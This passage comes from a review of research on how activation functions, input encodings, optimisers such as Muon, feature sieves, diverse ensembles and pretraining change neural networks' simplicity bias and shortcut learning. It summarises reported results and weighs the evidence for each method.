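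The method was designed for inputs with only a few dimensions, where training examples can lie close together. A classifier's input has thousands of pixel values, so these results are weak evidence about whether Fourier features would help with swans and bears.

### Periodic activations

*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020) introduces SIREN, a network that uses a sine as the activation function in every layer. In a comparison on one natural image, only SIREN and a ReLU network with wave-encoded inputs reproduced the picture accurately, and of these two only SIREN also reproduced its derivatives, the rates at which brightness changes across the picture. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so the derivatives of a SIREN are also SIRENs.

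*Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) explains that SIREN, which replaces ReLU with a sine, also needs starting weights that keep the spread of activity the same from layer to layer. The size of the starting weights mattered in tanh networks too.

*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) describes a much broader search using AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and refines program code. The best functions were typically a sum or product of two terms, the second often periodic, such as a sine. But the search selected for accuracy outside the range of the training data, where standard activation functions can't continue a repeating pattern. This gave periodic functions an advantage that they might not have on an ordinary test.

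### Different scales for different networks

Differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change, often have solutions that combine slow and fast waves. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* reviews several ways to turn the fast parts into slow ones that a network can learn quickly. One of them, PhaseDNN, writes the solution as

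u(x) = Σ_m [A_m(x) cos(ω_m x) + B_m(x) sin(ω_m x)]

A small network computes each A_m and B_m. The cosines and sines supply the fast variation, so the networks only have to learn how the height of each wave changes.

The review demonstrates this on the equation u″ + 205²u = sin 3x, with u fixed at 0 at both ends. PhaseDNN gave an accurate solution, while an ordinary network missed the fast oscillation. But PhaseDNN had been given the frequencies 0, 3 and 205, and the exact solution is a constant times sin 3x plus a constant times sin 205x. The small networks only had to learn those constants, which made the test easy. The frequencies can also be trained, but the number of waves needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten waves per input, six inputs would need a million combinations.

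MscaleDNN avoids that growth by rescaling the inputs. It feeds x, 2x, 4x and so on to separate networks and adds their outputs. For a network whose input is z = 128x, the fast wave sin(128x) is just sin(z). In a two-dimensional test, eight networks with 400 units per layer captured oscillations that a single network with 3,200 units per layer missed, although the single network had about eight times as many weights.

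Changing the loss can also help. The derivative of sin(kx) is k cos(kx), so a loss that penalises squared errors in the derivative weights an error at frequency k by k². The network then learns high frequencies faster, but according to the review, using higher derivatives can make training unstable.

### Learned activation functions

*Neural Redshift* traced much of the simplicity bias to the activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore used an algorithm to design an activation function for each task. The algorithm represents the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop moves the points to improve accuracy on held-out examples. The algorithm repeatedly restarts the network from new random weights so that the finished function will also work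 in later networks.

| Task | Effect of replacing ReLU with a learned function |
| --- | --- |
| Classify digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs | Little or none |
| Predict the class of the same images as a number | Clearly more accurate |
| Classify 16 sets of tabular data | Closed the gap with decision trees |
| Arithmetic with remainders | Faster learning, higher accuracy or both |

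For image classification, a search for an activation function started from ReLU and arrived at a smooth curve very similar to GeLU, which was already widely used. This supports the suggestion that engineers had found a suitable bias by trial and error.

The second task uses the same images as the first, but it needs a less smooth function. A handwritten 7 can look much like a 1, yet the network has to output numbers that are six apart. Tabular data can also require a function that changes abruptly, for instance if a shop's sales depend on the day of the week. But simple functions worked best on some of the tabular datasets, and ReLU performed quite well on those.

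In the arithmetic tasks, ReLU networks often show "grokking", meaning they memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. When the task was to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 27, learned functions made training about ten times faster. However, some networks with learned functions later became less accurate on new examples as training continued, which didn't happen to ReLU networks once they had generalised.

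Teney and colleagues also tried the method on images that joined a digit to a photograph. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits. Networks with an activation function optimised for the photographs did use them, but were less accurate than networks trained on data where only the photographs were informative. With enough further training, they went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search for this activation function needed validation images in which only the photograph matched the label, so someone still had to decide which feature the network should use.

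### How much bias suits a task

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of the bias in versions of CLIP, which are much larger than the networks in most of these studies. In ResNets they replaced ReLU with smoother versions, which strengthens the bias. In a vision transformer they rescaled the weights of the layer normalisation, which can strengthen or weaken it. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them. The table shows the setting that did best on each test and the change in score from the original setting:

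| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs, including newer test sets | Much stronger: 90.7 to 92.1 | Much stronger: 91.8 to 92.7 | Stronger: 93.7 to 94.0 |
| Wildlife photographs, familiar and unfamiliar | Slightly stronger: 34.9 to 36.6 | Slightly stronger: 35.9 to 39.5 | Slightly weaker: 35.3 to 36.7 |
| Images altered to cause errors (PGD attack) | Original: 41.2 | Slightly stronger: 33.9 to 35.5 | Much weaker: 21.7 to 32.5 |

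The clearest conflict is between ordinary accuracy and resistance to altered images. The setting that gave ResNet-50 its best ordinary accuracy on small photographs cut its accuracy under the PGD attack from 41.2% to 26.6%.

Some of the other differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Chang and colleagues infer that the vision transformer needed a weaker bias on wildlife photographs, but its score on the unfamiliar ones rose from 24.7 to about 26.6 whether they slightly weakened or strengthened the bias.

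They measure the bias by comparing a model's sensitivity to broad patterns in an image with its sensitivity to fine ones. This measures frequency in the image, not the frequency of the function the model computes, so a model could react only to broad patterns and still compute a complicated function of them.

### Changing the optimiser

The optimiser Muon can weaken the bias without any change to the network. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that it was used to train DeepSeek-V4. The update to a layer's weights combines separate directions, some much stronger than others, and Muon gives them all equal strength. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed.

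The researchers added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that indicated the label. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer, while those trained with Muon used the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. When the pixel was bright enough, the result reversed, and the networks trained with Muon recognised the digits better. Whether a preference for the strongest feature helps therefore depends on whether that feature is the one the network is meant to learn.

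Losing the preference can also stop a network from finding a shared rule. In another experiment, seven input formats and seven output formats all encoded the same four items, and the network was trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. It learned the shared rule and handled the other 35 pairings when trained with gradient descent, while with simplified Muon it fitted the 14 just as well but generalised poorly to the rest.

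Batch size can change this behaviour. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that the random variation between small batches makes Muon learn features one after another again. In vision and language models, smaller batches also led to simpler internal representations, which varied in fewer independent directions. Knowing which optimiser was used is therefore not enough to predict how strong the bias will be.

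### Erasing what is easy to read

The feature sieve, which Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, introduced, changes the objective to remove simple features during training. A small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the activity in one of the main network's early layers. If it succeeds, that layer already contains an easy clue. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the layers before it to lower a "forgetting loss":

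−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probability the auxiliary network gives to class i. The loss is lowest when every class gets 1/n, which means the auxiliary network can no longer tell the classes apart. The later layers then have to use other information.

The sieve worked almost perfectly on digits whose colour also indicated the label. When the colours were randomised, it got 99.5% right, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training. It helped much less on images that joined digits to photographs, where it got 62.4% right when the digits were randomised, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. Shah and colleagues' classifier did far better when trained on such photographs alone, so the sieve had recovered very little of the information about the label in the photographs.

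Results on natural images were better. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 65.8% on photographs of human activities with their usual backgrounds changed. It reached 72.1% when the researchers used photographs with changed backgrounds to choose the settings. The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but examples that expose it still help. Such examples also guard against treating the easiest feature to read as a shortcut, since it is sometimes the right one.

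### Models that must differ

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a set of models together and penalise them for relying on the same features:

total loss = Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σ_{i≠j} ∇fᵢ · ∇fⱼ

Lᵢ is the ordinary loss of model i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ∇fᵢ lists how the model's output responds to each input, whereas the gradients in earlier formulas were with respect to the weights. Suppose the inputs are one number for colour and one for shape. If two models both output the colour number, both gradients are (1, 0) and the penalty term is 1. If one model outputs the shape number instead, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the term falls to 0. Both models can still classify every training example correctly.

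The researchers tested this on images made of four blocks, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to predict the label. In every run, 32 ordinarily trained models all relied on the handwritten digit and did no better than chance when only another block was informative. A set of 32 models trained with the penalty learned to use patterns the ordinary models had ignored. Earlier ensembles failed to do this because nothing in their training made the models differ.

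Someone then has to choose a model from the set, which can't be done using the training data alone because all the models fit it. Teney and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples from new conditions, or having an expert inspect what each model relies on. This takes less work than labelling the shortcut in every training example, but it still requires information from outside the training data.

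### Pretraining as a change of prior

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules less difficult. If so, it changes the prior by giving those rules shorter descriptions. In the earlier example, the complex rule took 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, but the shortcut needed 0.2 extra bits for each example. If pretraining cut the 5,000-bit difference to 500, the learner would favour the complex rule after 500 / 0.2 = 2,500 examples instead of 25,000.

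Pretraining can also make complex shortcuts easier to learn. A network that has never seen writing would have to learn to recognise a printed watermark, but one that learned to read during pretraining could use it almost at once. Pretraining could therefore remove the protection that a preference for simplicity gives against such shortcuts.

Marty and colleagues propose this explanation without testing it, and evidence from other work is mixed. In Tiwari and Shenoy's comparison on human activities, ordinary training scored 35.3%, but 60.9% when it started from features learned without labels. Most of the sieve's advantage over ordinary training could therefore come from better starting features. Similarly, language models produced code in obscure programming languages more easily when they wrote Python, a familiar language, to generate it.

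On the other hand, large-scale pretraining did not stop CLIP from associating a watermark with cartons, and it may make the wrong solution easy to learn in emergent misalignment. Pretraining also isn't always necessary for complex tasks. Teney and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas, who found that a transformer could learn complex tasks when they trained only its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its inputs) and left its internal weights random.

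A more direct test would be to repeat Marty and colleagues' measurements from both random and pretrained weights, and check whether pretraining lowers the cost of the intended rule more than the cost of the shortcuts.

### From small networks to language models

Few of these methods have been tested on anything like a current language model:

| Change | Where researchers have used or tested it |
| --- | --- |
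| Pretraining | All large language models |
| Muon | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Fourier-type inputs | Word positions in transformers, and small networks for images and scenes |
| Smoother ReLU, rescaled layer normalisation | CLIP |
| Feature sieve | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 |
| Sets of diverse models | Small classifiers on top of a shared image network |
| Learned activation functions | Fully connected networks with a few layers |
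| Multi-scale networks | Differential equations |

Even the entries for language models provide little evidence about their simplicity bias. The waves in a transformer encode each word's position, which doesn't make it easier to learn a complicated function of what the words mean. Engineers adopted Muon mainly because it trains networks faster. Dragutinović and colleagues tested its effect on generalisation only in small models, the most realistic of which was a two-layer transformer.

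The computing power needed is one obstacle to larger tests. Teney and colleagues used a single laptop for all their experiments on diverse models. Testing a new activation function in a large language model would normally mean repeating pretraining, because the existing weights were learned with the old one. Chang and colleagues changed the activation function in pretrained CLIP models without further training, and accuracy rose by up to 5.4 percentage points on some tasks. However, they report the best setting for each task, and the options included the original ReLU, so the reported score could not be lower than the original.
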